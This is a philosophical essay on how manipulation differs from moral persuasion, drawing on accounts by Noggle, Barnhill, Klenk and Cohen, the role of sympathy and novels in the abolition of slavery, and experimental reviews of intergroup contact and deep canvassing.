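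Werner's examples make this harder to accept. A racist school principal talks down to a student from an oppressed group because he thinks she ought to fear his own group. He may also want his tone to stop her thinking clearly, because he considers unthinking obedience ideal for her. Egon believes that other people are in their ideal condition when their beliefs, desires and emotions best serve his interests. Even when he deceives or frightens them, he isn't trying to lead them away from what he considers their ideal, so on this account he never manipulates them. Werner finds this backwards, because self-centredness and lack of concern for others usually make people more manipulative.

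Werner also argues that the standard wrongly counts some people as manipulators. Suppose the principal, out of professional habit, treats the student with respect and helps her learn. By his own standards he has led her astray, so he seems to have manipulated her. This objection is weaker, because Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt, and a principal who acts out of habit need not be trying to make the student fall short of any norm.

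On Noggle's account, some fanatics do manipulate. In a note, he describes someone who deliberately puts another person into a less than ideal condition in order to bring her from there to an ideal one. He counts this as manipulation but leaves open whether it is sometimes permissible. However sincerely Nadia's hosts believe in the result, they manipulate her if they keep her awake because tired people forget their objections, but not if they do it because they think night vigils sharpen the mind. The only fanatics who don't count as manipulators are those who also sincerely approve of each step on the way, such as Werner's principal.

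Werner finds the phrase "ideal for the target" ambiguous. It seems to require an influencer to judge by ideals he himself endorses and also to judge what is ideal for the other person. To do both, he might imagine himself in her position but otherwise unchanged, which may tell him little about what is good for her. Or he might imagine having all her traits, values and commitments, but then he is using her ideals and not his own. Werner argues that the account gives the influencer no way to choose between these.

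The ambiguity is worst when the influence is meant to change someone's values. If the missionary imagines himself in Tom's position while keeping his own faith, he will conclude that Tom should worship. If he imagines having Tom's values as well, he will conclude that Tom is fine as he is and that converting him would lead him astray. Whether he manipulates Tom therefore depends on how much of Tom's outlook he has to adopt before he judges.

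Werner doubts that anyone can settle this without taking a view on what is good for people. A book that matches Aretha Franklin's life and not David Hume's isn't a biography of Hume just because its author thinks it is. Similarly, Egon's belief about what suits Egon may not be a belief about other people's good, even if he sincerely describes it that way. But if a critic can reject an influencer's ideals because they are too far from the target's real good, the standard no longer depends only on the influencer's ideals.

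### Barnhill's self-interest clause

Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's account but thinks it covers too much. In one of her invented examples, a political adviser tells President George W. Bush that invading Iraq and approving torture will help him win re-election. This sways Bush, although he ought to care less about his career and more about the people he will harm. The adviser has made Bush fall short of ideals that the adviser himself accepts, but Barnhill thinks the adviser has only given advice, because he appealed to Bush's self-interest.

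Barnhill can't require that manipulation harm the target, because a nurse who flirts with a stubborn heart patient to get him to take his medicine manipulates him for his own good. She therefore asks whether the target falls short of the ideals in a way that is typically not in the target's self-interest. She adds a clause to cover an adviser who secretly works for Bush's opponent and stirs up Bush's malice towards his rival so that voters will notice it in a debate. Such malice might usually help Bush compete, but here it is likely to hurt him. In her final version, a manipulator intentionally and directly influences someone so that they fall short of the manipulator's ideals for them, in ways that are typically against their self-interest or likely to be so in the situation.

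This clause has an awkward result when someone's values are changed. Suppose a man thinks people ought to pity farm animals, but a meat company pays him to make Nadia stop pitying them. He makes her fall short of his ideal, but he has not manipulated her if it is usually in her interest to lose a concern that costs her money and causes her trouble. A second man thinks such pity is excessive and arouses it in her for a fee. He has manipulated her, because excessive pity is typically a burden. On this view, it is easier to manipulate people into making sacrifices than into being selfish, which will seem odd to anyone who thinks corrupting a person is at least as bad as exploiting her kindness.

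A deep change of values can also change what a person thinks is in her interest. Someone who gives her savings to a religious order may believe that she is better off poor. A critic who says the gift is against her self-interest needs a view of well-being that doesn't depend on her new values.

Barnhill's word "directly" matters for the retreat. She holds that a father who slips his daughter a drug to make her agreeable wrongs her but doesn't manipulate her, because manipulation acts more directly on belief, desire and emotion. Keeping Nadia awake seems closer to drugging her than to flattering her. Barnhill admits she hasn't made "directly" precise, since she counts it as manipulation to bake cookies so that a house smells inviting to buyers.

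### Bad reasons and weak wills

Claudia Mills proposed a definition close to Noggle's in 1995. In the passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a manipulator knowingly offers someone bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. Like Noggle's, her definition depends on what the influencer believes. The cynical politician therefore manipulates his crowd if he presents their pride as a good reason to vote for him, and the missionary does not manipulate Tom.

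The requirement of disguise helps distinguish the politician from an honest outsider. An atheist might say to a Christian landlord, "I don't believe in your scripture, but it tells you to shelter strangers." She openly appeals to a reason she doesn't accept. The political theorist Keith Dowding would apparently rule out her remark, since his conditions for ideal democratic persuasion forbid such appeals. That seems too strict for a society whose members disagree about basic values.

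Noggle objects that some manipulators offer no reasons. This is a serious gap for basic values. The people at the retreat may give Nadia no argument that animals matter, and simply surround her with others who take it for granted.

Pressure is difficult for Noggle as well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail don't seem to involve a trick or to leave the target in a faulty state of mind. Noggle's Mistake Account, set out in 2020 and developed in a 2025 book, is meant to cover them. On this account, manipulators influence people by getting them to make some kind of mistake, and pressure does so by producing weakness of will. For example, a father may buy his nagging son a phone only to stop the noise, while still thinking it a bad idea. He then acts against his own judgment of what he has most reason to do.

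Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes cases of pressure that may not fit this account. Carola's husband, a terrible cook, says he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. If she thinks he might really do it, eating the lunch may be the best thing she can do, and she shows no weakness of will. A defender of Noggle could call this a threat and therefore coercion, but that reply is less plausible for Klenk's other example, a student who hates drinking but joins in to keep his cheap room in a fraternity house.

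Weakness of will also explains what people do under pressure better than it explains what they come to value. On the third night of the retreat, Nadia might show weakness of will by promising to give up meat because she wants to be left alone, while still thinking there is nothing wrong with eating it. If a month later she sincerely thinks eating meat is wrong and acts accordingly, her will follows her judgment, and any remaining mistake must lie in the judgment itself or in how she came to it. Werner observes that the word "mistake" leaves open whose perspective we should use to identify one. For a basic value, this brings back the premise that error needs a standard independent of the judge's attitudes.

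### Influence that is careless about reasons

Noggle, Barnhill and Mills all define manipulation partly by what the influencer thinks is good or bad for the target to believe, want or feel. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, looks instead at what the influencer fails to care about. On his definition, someone manipulates a person if and only if

- he aims to get her to do, think or feel something by a certain method;
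- he disregards whether this method reveals to her any reasons she may have for it.

Klenk likens such a person to a bullshitter in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, who doesn't care whether what he says is true.

In one of Klenk's examples, Zaire, an expert in online advertising, has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, but she begins to doubt her decision. The marketers may have no opinion about whether she should have children. Klenk thinks they still manipulate her, because they choose advertisements for their effect on sales and don't care whether the advertisements show her any reason to become a parent.

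This definition covers many of the fanatics who pose a problem for Noggle's account. Egon manipulates people whenever he doesn't care whether his methods show them reasons. So does the principal who wants his student to obey without thinking. The missionary manipulates his congregation, despite his sincerity, if he would keep using hymns as long as they filled the church, but not if he would give them up on learning that they helped nobody see a reason to worship. Klenk also counts as manipulative a politician who, like Gorin's Green, offers good arguments only because they win votes.

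Klenk's test is whether the influencer cares about reasons, so applying it doesn't require judging the resulting values. A critic can show that Nadia's hosts would have kept her awake regardless of how it affected her grasp of reasons, without deciding whether animals matter. The same evidence would count against the hosts in the mirror case.

Hosts who do care are harder to classify. If they only have to try to reveal what they take to be reasons, a careful fanatic doesn't manipulate anyone, and the standard is again the influencer's own ideal. *Interpersonal Manipulation* also requires that the method would in fact reveal reasons to the target. Taken literally, this means that careful hosts manipulate Nadia if animals' suffering gives her no reason to stop eating meat, and may not manipulate her if it does. Klenk explains that a method reveals reasons if it makes someone more likely to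 do what her reasons support because she recognises them, and he allows that feelings can help her recognise them. But he calls the idea unclear and potentially controversial. It is certainly controversial when the method gives someone a new basic value, since Williams and McDowell disagreed about whether a person has reasons that her present motives give her no way to reach. So for influencers who care about reasons, Klenk's account still depends on a disputed standard for what counts as a reason.

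Much of ordinary life also counts as manipulation under his definition. Parents often get small children to do things without trying to show them why, and many sellers care only about the sale. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't treat "manipulation" as a term of criticism. Someone who shows that Nadia's hosts manipulated her, in his sense, still has to explain what was wrong with it.

### Manipulation without a strict definition

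*An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025) counts even more ordinary acts as manipulation. In its examples, a man sets his alarm clock ten minutes fast to hurry himself out of bed, tells his daughter that dressing quickly will prove she is grown up, and greets a bad-tempered landlord with a big smile. After reviewing the main definitions, Cohen suspects that no definition can capture the concept. His own theory treats manipulation as a cluster, in which cases share enough of a set of features but need not all have any single feature in common. He also denies that manipulation is even typically bad.

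The philosopher Felicia Ackerman had already suggested something similar. Barnhill reports that Ackerman listed sixteen conditions that bear on whether an action is manipulative, such as deviousness, ulterior motives, pressure and benefit to the manipulator, but doubted that anyone could say exactly which combinations are enough. Barnhill finds the idea tempting, and jokes that she will resort to it when critics offer counterexamples to her own definition.

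Cohen's claim that manipulation isn't typically bad depends partly on his examples. Many people wouldn't count smiling at the landlord as manipulation, and the fewer such cases we include, the worse manipulation looks. But his cluster view doesn't depend on that claim, because someone could think manipulation is usually wrong and still doubt that nagging, flattery and false evidence have one thing in common.

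If Cohen is right, a critic can't show that someone's values changed for the worse just by showing that manipulation changed them. She has to say which feature of the influence she objects to and why it matters. At the retreat, the feature might be the lack of sleep or the pressure to agree, and with the chatbot it might be the hidden instruction. People who disagree about eating meat can still agree on whether these features were present. But they may find no exact line between manipulation and moral persuasion, since a sincere sermon that ends with a hymn shares some features with the retreat.

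## Whether stories, acquaintance and sympathy can give moral reasons

Much of the moral change people now celebrate seems to have happened without argument. People wept over novels, or got to know neighbours they had despised, and afterwards cared about people who hadn't mattered to them before. If this kind of influence is manipulation, then manipulation produced a good deal of moral progress.

### Sympathy and the rise of human rights

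David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone can't move anyone to act, and that moral judgments come from feeling. By sympathy he meant the process by which one person's feeling passes to another. A woman who sees signs of grief in a stranger's face forms an idea of his grief, and the idea becomes so lively that she begins to grieve too. This happens more easily when the stranger resembles her or lives nearby. Hume thought people correct for this when they judge character, by taking a point of view they can share with others. A man may feel more affection for a faithful servant than for Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history, but he doesn't conclude that the servant is more admirable.

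The American philosopher Richard Rorty, in *Human Rights, Rationality, and Sentimentality*, a lecture he gave in Oxford in 1993, turned this view into practical advice. He began with reports from the war in Bosnia that Serb fighters no longer regarded Muslims as human. Someone who thinks this way can accept every argument for human rights, because he doesn't believe those rights apply to his victims. Rorty therefore urged supporters of human rights to concentrate on "manipulating sentiments", above all by telling long, sad stories. Eurozine's *Rorty and the democratic power of the novel* recounts that he thought novels, journalism and even comic books did more than theory to make people see strangers as "one of us". In a short essay, *Liberalism, Sympathy and Security*, Rorty wrote that it was "wrong, but not irrational" for the ancient Greeks to hold slaves. He thought modern Europeans and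 Americans are better than slaveholders were at imagining themselves in a slave's place, but no better at reasoning.

Hunt (2007), in *Inventing Human Rights*, gives a history that fits Rorty's view. She concentrates on three novels written as letters: Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740) and *Clarissa* (1747–48), and Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Julie* (1761). With no narrator, readers seemed to get the heroine's feelings directly from her, and they found that a servant girl like Pamela had as full an inner life as her master. One retired officer told Rousseau that he had never wept "such delicious tears" as at Julie's death. Hunt argues that such readers learned to identify with people of another class or sex, and that this helped make equal rights seem self-evident. All three novels appeared shortly before the phrase "the rights of man" came into use.

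The timing is suggestive, but Hunt acknowledges that the effect is hard to prove or measure. French peasants, who made up as much as 80% of the population, rarely read novels. The London Review of Books points out that she passes over the fiction that dealt most directly with injustice in favour of stories about private love. The declarations of rights also left women out, even though men had wept for the heroines Clarissa and Julie.

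Thomas Jefferson is an awkward case for both Hunt and Rorty because he had read a good deal of the kind of story that Rorty prescribes, yet he went on owning slaves. In 1771, he recommended Richardson, Rousseau and other novelists to a relative by marriage because he thought fiction arouses a strong desire to do charitable acts. Five years later, he wrote that all men are created equal. Rorty uses him as an example of someone who could write this and still own slaves because he doubted that Black people were capable of much reflection.

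### The campaign against slavery

According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), the British campaign against slavery flooded the country with pamphlets, poems, sermons and pictures about the slave trade within a few years, local groups petitioned Parliament, and people of different classes and churches boycotted slave-grown sugar. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution halted the campaign for a time, but British activists and rebellious slaves revived it. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833.

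Feeling was clearly part of this, but seeing the suffering at first hand was not enough. John Newton, a deeply religious man who commanded slave ships, had seen more of the trade than almost anyone who read an abolitionist poem. Yet the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* reports that he had no scruples about it at the time, and came to look back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. Slaveholders also saw the suffering at first hand, since they lived alongside the people they enslaved.

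In *Moral bias and corrective practices*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2015) attributes such blindness to the biases that come with power. White abolitionists relied on the ordinary methods of moral philosophy, such as asking slaveholders to apply the Golden Rule, and in her view these methods largely failed. Slaveholders had answers to such arguments. Richard Furman, a Baptist minister in South Carolina, argued in 1823 that a father may want his son to obey him, but the Golden Rule doesn't oblige him to obey his son. By the same reasoning, a master need not give a slave what he himself would want in the slave's position.

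Anderson thinks open, practical resistance to slavery and Black people's own participation in the dispute over it worked better. A slaveholder who merely imagines himself as a slave can also make up the slave's opinions. He can't do this with a Black speaker who demands an answer from him, and whose speech is evidence against the belief that Black people can't reason.

Argument did sometimes succeed. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, describes a slaveholder named Brisbane whose confidence in slavery was shaken by reading an argument rather than a sad story. The history therefore supports a weaker claim than Rorty's. Sympathy helped to end slavery, but so did argument, protest, revolt and the presence of Black people in the debate.

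### The dilemma about moral progress

Even this weaker claim causes trouble for anyone who wants to separate moral persuasion from manipulation. The argument runs as follows:

1. Stories, acquaintance and sympathy brought about much moral progress.
2. They did this without giving people reasons.
3. To change people's values without giving them reasons is to manipulate them.

It follows that much moral progress came from manipulation. One could avoid this conclusion by dropping the last premise and allowing people to change one another's values without giving reasons. But then propagandists would also be allowed to use the same means.

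In the eighteenth century, Denis Diderot, who admired Richardson, wrote that his novels draw the reader to the good "with an impetuosity one does not recognize", which comes close to describing a hidden influence. In 1755, the French cleric Armand-Pierre Jacquin published 400 pages arguing that novels led readers to scorn their parents and their marriage vows. Hunt shows that admirers and critics agreed that the books had a powerful effect but disagreed about whether it was good.

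Defenders of slavery also appealed to feeling. Ryrie (2015), in *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, describes some Protestants defending slavery "ever more idealistically" while others attacked it ever more forcefully. After Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) won sympathy for slaves, Southern writers replied with novels about kind masters and contented slaves.

D. W. Griffith's film *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) is a harder case, because it uses sympathy to arouse contempt. The film follows a white Southern family through the American Civil War and the years after it. The youngest daughter leaps to her death to escape a Black man who is pursuing her, and the film presents the Ku Klux Klan as rescuers. Audiences grieved for a girl they had got to know, much as Richardson's readers grieved for Clarissa, and through that grief they came to hate Black people.

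Sympathy can also mislead people when nobody is trying to stir up hatred. In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom compares empathy, by which he means feeling what someone else feels, to a spotlight that picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. He cites an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues about Sheri, a terminally ill ten-year-old waiting for treatment. Participants who had imagined how she felt were more willing to move her up the waiting list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, in a 2011 article also called "Against Empathy", argues that people empathise more readily with those who are attractive or similar to them, and he thinks anger at injustice is a better motive. Rorty once remarked that people calmly slaughter pigs but form societies to protect koalas, even though pigs do better on intelligence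 tests, because a pig's face is the wrong shape for humanlike expressions.

An adequate reply to the dilemma should therefore explain what is wrong with Griffith's film, and it shouldn't count Sheri's charm as a reason to treat her first.

### Stories as evidence about other lives

Perhaps stories give people reasons, because they contain evidence. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, published his life story in 1789, and British readers learned from it what happened on slave ships. A reader who already hated cruelty could then conclude that she ought to oppose the slave trade. Nobody would call this manipulation if what Equiano reported was true.

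Novels are a harder case because Pamela never existed, so Richardson's book can't be testimony about her. But a novelist can describe how it might feel to depend for one's living on a man who won't accept a refusal, which no one could learn from statistics about domestic service. Readers who have been servants can say whether the description is right.

This reply deals with much of Griffith's film, which presents as history a version of the years after the war that historians have shown to be false. His viewers' fear therefore rests largely on false beliefs. Even a truthful storyteller can mislead by choosing which facts to tell. A newspaper that accurately reports every crime by an immigrant, and no others, gives its readers a false idea of how dangerous immigrants are, which crime figures can correct. Fuller information is also the remedy in Sheri's case, since participants also need to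 know about the other children.

Evidence about other lives supports only derived values. Newton knew what happened on slave ships. If a slaveholder has watched a flogging, understands how much it hurts and doesn't care, he learns no new facts from another story about flogging.

### Stories as training in moral perception

Some philosophers reply that Newton did miss something, although it wasn't a fact he could have recorded in the ship's log. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), Iris Murdoch gives the example of a woman who finds her son's wife vulgar and tiresomely childish. She always treats her daughter-in-law well, but she suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, and tries to look again. In time, she comes to find the young woman refreshingly simple and spontaneous. Nobody has argued with the mother-in-law or told her anything new, but Murdoch thinks she now sees her daughter-in-law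 more justly.

Martha Nussbaum argues in *Love's Knowledge* (1990) that novels can train people to see in this way, because a novelist like Henry James describes particular people more finely than any general principle could. Cora Diamond makes a related point about animals in "Eating Meat and Eating People" (1978). She argues that people's refusal to eat their dead is part of how they understand a human being, as someone and not as food, rather than the result of weighing the interests of the dead. A poem may similarly lead a reader to see a bird as a fellow creature. Lovibond describes Murdoch and Diamond as allies against the idea that moral thought is just one branch of thought among others. If they are right, the slaughterhouse film changed how Nadia saw the pig, and she didn't see it first and add a value afterwards.

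But one can also train people to see badly. Griffith's viewers learned to see a threat when a Black man approached. We can also reverse Murdoch's example, so that a woman who has always found her daughter-in-law spontaneous decides that she herself has been too indulgent, looks again and sees someone vulgar. Murdoch accepts that some people would say the mother-in-law in the original example deceives herself. She replies that she is imagining a case in which love or justice moves the woman, but this settles the question by stipulation.

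Nussbaum offers a partial test in *Poetic Justice* (1995). She borrows Adam Smith's judicious spectator, who feels with the people in a story but sees accurately what is happening and has nothing personal at stake. She also wants readers to compare their responses with those of others. Griffith's white viewers often failed this test, since they had the history wrong and feared for their own position.

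The test is less able to correct for charm. Richardson's full title for *Pamela* describes her as a "Beautiful Young Damsel", and readers with nothing at stake may still have cared more for her than for a plain and bad-tempered cook. The test also does not settle a disagreement between two impartial and well-informed spectators when one sees the pig as a fellow creature and the other as food.

### Stories that remove a bias

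Waking a juror during a trial gives him no reason to acquit or convict, but it isn't manipulation, because it lets him respond to the reasons others are presenting. Stories and acquaintance might work the same way, by removing something that stopped a person from responding to reasons. If so, their effect would be the opposite of that of Nadia's sleepless retreat, and the last premise of the dilemma would be false.

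Slavery seems to fit this pattern. A planter whose income depends on slaves has a motive to dismiss their complaints, and his habit of command makes them easy to dismiss. Fear can have a similar effect. Rorty thinks people sympathise with strangers only when they feel secure, and attributes the spread of liberal attitudes in the United States between 1945 and 1980 mainly to prosperity. He offers prosperity as a cause of those attitudes, not a justification for them, but one could treat insecurity as a bias that prosperity removed.

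Griffith's admirers could describe his film in the same terms, as a cure for sentimental ideas about equality. To answer them, we need a way to identify bias without assuming which side is right. One way is to ask whether a person's judgment depends on something she considers irrelevant. If a planter admits that owning slaves doesn't make slavery right, but he would change his mind about slavery if he sold his slaves, then by his own standards his judgment is biased.

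Sympathy often fails this test too. Few people think that the shape of an animal's face affects how much its pain matters, or that Sheri deserves treatment first because they have heard more about her. Bloom recommends relying less on empathy and more on compassion, a concern for people's welfare that doesn't require sharing their feelings. *Resisting Empathy Bias with Pragmatist Ethics* (Kidder 2019) recommends instead that people deliberately try to empathise with groups they find it hard to feel for. Hume's shared point of view is an older remedy for the same fault.

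The test works only where people agree about what is irrelevant. By this standard, a racist who thinks race is relevant in itself shows no bias when he sympathizes more with people of one race than another. And removing a bias doesn't itself give the person a reason to respond to. If Williams was right that reasons depend on a person's existing motives, waking the juror helps only if he already cares about justice.

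### Rorty's refusal of a deeper justification

Rorty would have agreed that abolitionists manipulated sentiments but denied that this counts against them. According to Fernandes's *Richard Rorty On Rights*, Rorty claimed in his lecture that nobody can justify human rights and that reason is useless for promoting them. If Rorty is right, changing people's values without justifying them is not a fault particular to stories, because no other method would have justified them either.

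Rorty could still object that Griffith's film makes people crueller, and that liberals hate cruelty. Griffith's admirers could answer from their own values, and Rorty would agree that there is no neutral judge to decide between them. ZNetwork's *Society's Pliers* argues that historical "stories" told without any attempt at objectivity can serve only as propaganda or manipulation. This objection is strongest where facts are in dispute, and an advocate of sad stories can still insist that they be accurate. Rorty also said that a liberal society should call true whatever emerges from free and open encounters, which excludes winning people over by force or censorship. But it wouldn't exclude Griffith's film if audiences were free to watch other films.

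*Suffering, Sympathy, and Security* (2009) argues that Rorty doesn't sustain his claim that no facts common to all cultures are morally relevant. Rorty himself writes that everyone except a few sociopaths is capable of sympathy, and people everywhere can suffer. He could reply that these facts explain why sentimental education works without showing that anyone ought to undergo it. That reply is consistent, but it means that if the hosts of Nadia's retreat had used only sad, accurate stories and left her free to go, he could have objected to the result but not to their method.

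### Whether progress shows that a method is sound

It is circular to argue that sympathy is a good guide to what matters because it helped to end slavery, since people who judge that ending slavery was progress use values that sympathy helped to give them. Had the slaveholders won, their descendants might have cited the survival of slavery as evidence that hard-heartedness is a good guide. This circularity doesn't show that abolition was a mistake, just as needing our eyes to check our eyesight doesn't show that we should distrust them. But the argument won't persuade someone who doesn't already share those values.

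Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, tries to identify progress "without begging the question" by judging how a change came about. If people changed their norms because they learned something or reduced a bias, that is a reason to think the new norms are better. She also recommends experiments in living, in which people try a new way of life and see how it goes. Emancipation was such an experiment, and slaveholders had predicted that freed people wouldn't work without compulsion.

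The results of an experiment in living need interpretation, however. In Jamaica, many freed people left the plantations to farm plots of their own, and sugar production fell. Planters saw this as failure, but a family growing its own food could call it a success. Anderson answers that everyone affected should take part in designing and interpreting the experiment, because this makes them more likely to correct a systematic bias. The planters would have rejected that rule, since it gives a freed labourer's verdict the same standing as theirs. The rule also doesn't apply directly to Nadia's case, because pigs can't interpret an experiment in farming.

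Nearly every country now condemns slavery, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the condemnation spread largely from one source. It might provide more independent evidence if many societies had come to reject slavery separately. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown traces the British abolition campaign to the particular circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argues that abolition was contingent, since slavery existed in many civilisations and only one lasting movement against it ever arose. Enslaved people in many places fought back, but someone can resist his own enslavement without rejecting slavery in general.

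In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell begin with a causal theory that doesn't presuppose which values are correct. On this theory, people evolved to respond flexibly to their surroundings. Signs of disease, scarcity or attack make them hostile to outsiders, and in safer conditions they can extend moral concern more widely. This resembles Rorty's claim about security, but Buchanan and Powell give reasoning a larger role. They distinguish a change that merely has good results from moral progress in the full sense, in which people use their capacity to examine and revise their own norms. They treat their list of kinds of progress as provisional and don't assume that every widening of concern is an improvement.

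The theory helps explain what a propagandist does. Someone who portrays a minority as diseased or violent imitates the signs of danger that make people hostile, and investigators can check whether the danger is real. Griffith's film does this, while Equiano's account of the slave ships doesn't. But the causal theory treats concern for outsiders as a response to conditions too, so it can't by itself show that safe people judge better than frightened ones. It also provides no objection to someone who has the facts right, feels safe and still thinks outsiders' suffering doesn't matter.

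## What experiments on contact and personal stories have found

The history of abolition can't show how much stories or acquaintance contributed by themselves, because argument, boycotts and revolt happened in the same years. Experiments can separate such causes by randomly assigning people to meet members of another group, hear a personal story or study an argument, and later comparing them with people who did something else. Most of the experiments measure prejudice, which combines beliefs about what a group is like with views about how its members should be treated. So a fall in prejudice may involve a change of values or only a change in factual beliefs.

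### Contact between groups

In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the social psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that people become less prejudiced against a group when they deal with its members under the right conditions. Researchers usually list four conditions: the groups have equal status in the situation, they share a goal, they cooperate to reach it, and authorities, law or custom support the contact. Allport warned that without this kind of deeper engagement, "the more contact the more trouble".

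Pettigrew and Tropp (2006), in *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory*, pooled 515 studies covering about 250,000 people in 38 countries. People who had more contact with another group usually showed less prejudice, even towards members they had never met. Allport's conditions seemed to help but not to be necessary. But most of the studies were surveys, and only 5% were experiments. Someone who already likes immigrants is more likely to make immigrant friends, so surveys may show a link between contact and tolerance even if contact changed no one's attitudes.

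Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, reviewed the 27 experiments they found that assigned face-to-face contact at random and measured its effects at least a day after it began. On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. But larger studies tended to find smaller effects, which suggests that some small studies with disappointing results were never published. In three of the studies, the researchers had filed a plan of analysis in advance, which left them less room to pick out favorable results afterwards. The average effect in those three was 0.016 standard deviations, which is close to zero. None of the studies of racial or ethnic contact included anyone over 25.

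Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, tried to avoid the problem of unpublished results by starting from public registers, where researchers record what they will measure before they analyse it. He found results for 41 registered experiments with 39,623 participants, and counted only the outcomes the researchers had named in advance as primary. Contact alone reduced prejudice by 0.08 standard deviations, about as much as raising the share of people who give a tolerant answer from 50% to 54%. Contact combined with something else, such as job training, had an average effect of 0.13 standard deviations.

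The newest review is more favourable. In *Reducing Prejudice*, Clochard (2026) pooled 61 papers on randomised in-person contact, whether or not the studies were registered, and found an average effect of 0.29. He also found signs of selective publication and reporting, but the effect remained positive after he corrected for this.

| Review | Evidence | Average effect, in standard deviations | Average in registered or pre-planned studies |
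|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, mostly surveys | 0.43 | – |
| Paluck, Green and Green | 27 randomised studies | 0.39 | 0.016 (3 studies) |
| Lowe | 41 registered experiments, some of them online | – | 0.08 for contact alone, 0.13 when combined |
| Clochard | 61 papers on randomised contact in person | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The 2025 and 2026 reviews give estimates that are lower than the old one but above zero. Their estimates differ partly because they count different outcomes. Lowe applied his own rules to 13 experiments that an earlier version of Clochard's review had also covered, and got an average of 0.04, compared with Clochard's 0.12.

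It remains unsettled whether contact works better under Allport's conditions. Lowe found that in-person experiments meeting all four did not have larger effects. But in his earlier experiment, which randomly assigned Indian men of different castes to cricket teams, playing alongside men of other castes made participants friendlier towards them, while playing against them had, if anything, the opposite effect. Clochard found that experiments with more of a common goal had smaller effects, though he warns that this is only a correlation. He also asked outside raters to judge the experiments, and they thought none fully met any of the conditions. Researchers may disagree about the conditions partly because experiments have rarely met them.

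The effects of contact do not always last. Norwegian soldiers who shared a room with women during eight weeks of training held more egalitarian views afterwards, but Lowe reports that the difference had disappeared six months later. In West Bengal, boys who attended two-week camps for Hindus and Muslims still had more friends from the other religion after a year. Lowe estimates that about a quarter of future contact programmes would make relations worse.

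### Mixed football teams in Iraq

One trial clearly shows a limit to the effects of contact. In 2014, the Islamic State captured Mosul and drove about 100,000 Christians into Iraqi Kurdistan, many of whom believed that their Muslim neighbours had helped the group. For *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) organised two-month football leagues for displaced Christian amateurs. Each team received three extra players, and Mousa chose at random whether they were Muslims, who had also fled the Islamic State, or more Christians. Local Christian organisations supported the leagues and teammates had to cooperate to win, so the contact came close to what Allport recommended.

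Christians from mixed teams were 13 percentage points more likely to say they wouldn't mind joining a mixed team next season, and 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship prize. Six months later, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims.

Mousa detected no change in behaviour off the field. She gave every player a voucher for a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul, 40 minutes away by car, and invited them all to a dinner and dance with players' families. Christians from mixed teams were not detectably more likely to use the voucher or attend. They also did not feel more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours or blame Muslim civilians less for what Christians had suffered. However, they agreed more strongly that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary.

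Other trials show a similar pattern. Lowe compared outcomes within the same experiments and found that contact improved attitudes to a whole group by 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations less than it improved relations that could include the people participants had met. But only a few experiments had measured both outcomes, and Clochard found that contact improved both.

This limit might come from good reasoning rather than a failure of contact, since three decent teammates are weak evidence about a city of strangers. Lowe asks whether people generalise too little or are right to give little weight to a small sample. A player who concluded from three teammates that every Muslim could be trusted would count as a success in most of these studies, even though he had reasoned badly.

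A basic value doesn't depend on such a sample. If a Muslim stranger's suffering matters as much as a Christian's, it matters whether or not Muslims make good teammates. Someone who plays alongside a Muslim could learn this or merely grow fond of his teammate, and his choice of training partners would look the same either way.

### Conversations on the doorstep

Campaigners in the United States have tried to change voters' attitudes to groups by exchanging personal stories with them at their front doors, a method called deep canvassing. In May 2015, the journal *Science* retracted an early study of canvassing by Michael LaCour and Donald Green, according to PBS's *Face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*. LaCour denied the accusations against him but said he lacked proof because the original data had been destroyed.

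Broockman and Kalla (2016) carried out a new trial in Miami, where the county commission had just banned discrimination against transgender people. The conversations lasted about ten minutes and went as follows:

1. The canvasser knocks without warning, checks the voter's name and says which campaign group she volunteers for.
2. She tells the voter that he may have to vote on whether to repeal the law, and asks him to explain his view.
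3. She shows him a video with arguments on both sides, and explains what "transgender" means. If she is transgender herself, she says so.
4. She asks him about a time when people judged him negatively for being different.
5. She encourages him to see in his own experience something of what transgender people go through.
6. She asks whether the conversation has changed his mind, and if so how.

The comparison group talked with a canvasser about recycling, so that people willing to talk to strangers would not be compared with people who weren't. The researchers compared only those who had come to the door, a total of 501 people across the two groups. The voters then answered online surveys that asked about dozens of other subjects and did not mention the visit.

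Voters who had talked about transgender people rated them about 10 points higher on a "feeling thermometer", a scale for reporting how warmly one feels towards a group. The difference lasted at least three months, and conversations with canvassers who weren't transgender also raised ratings. For comparison, Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012.

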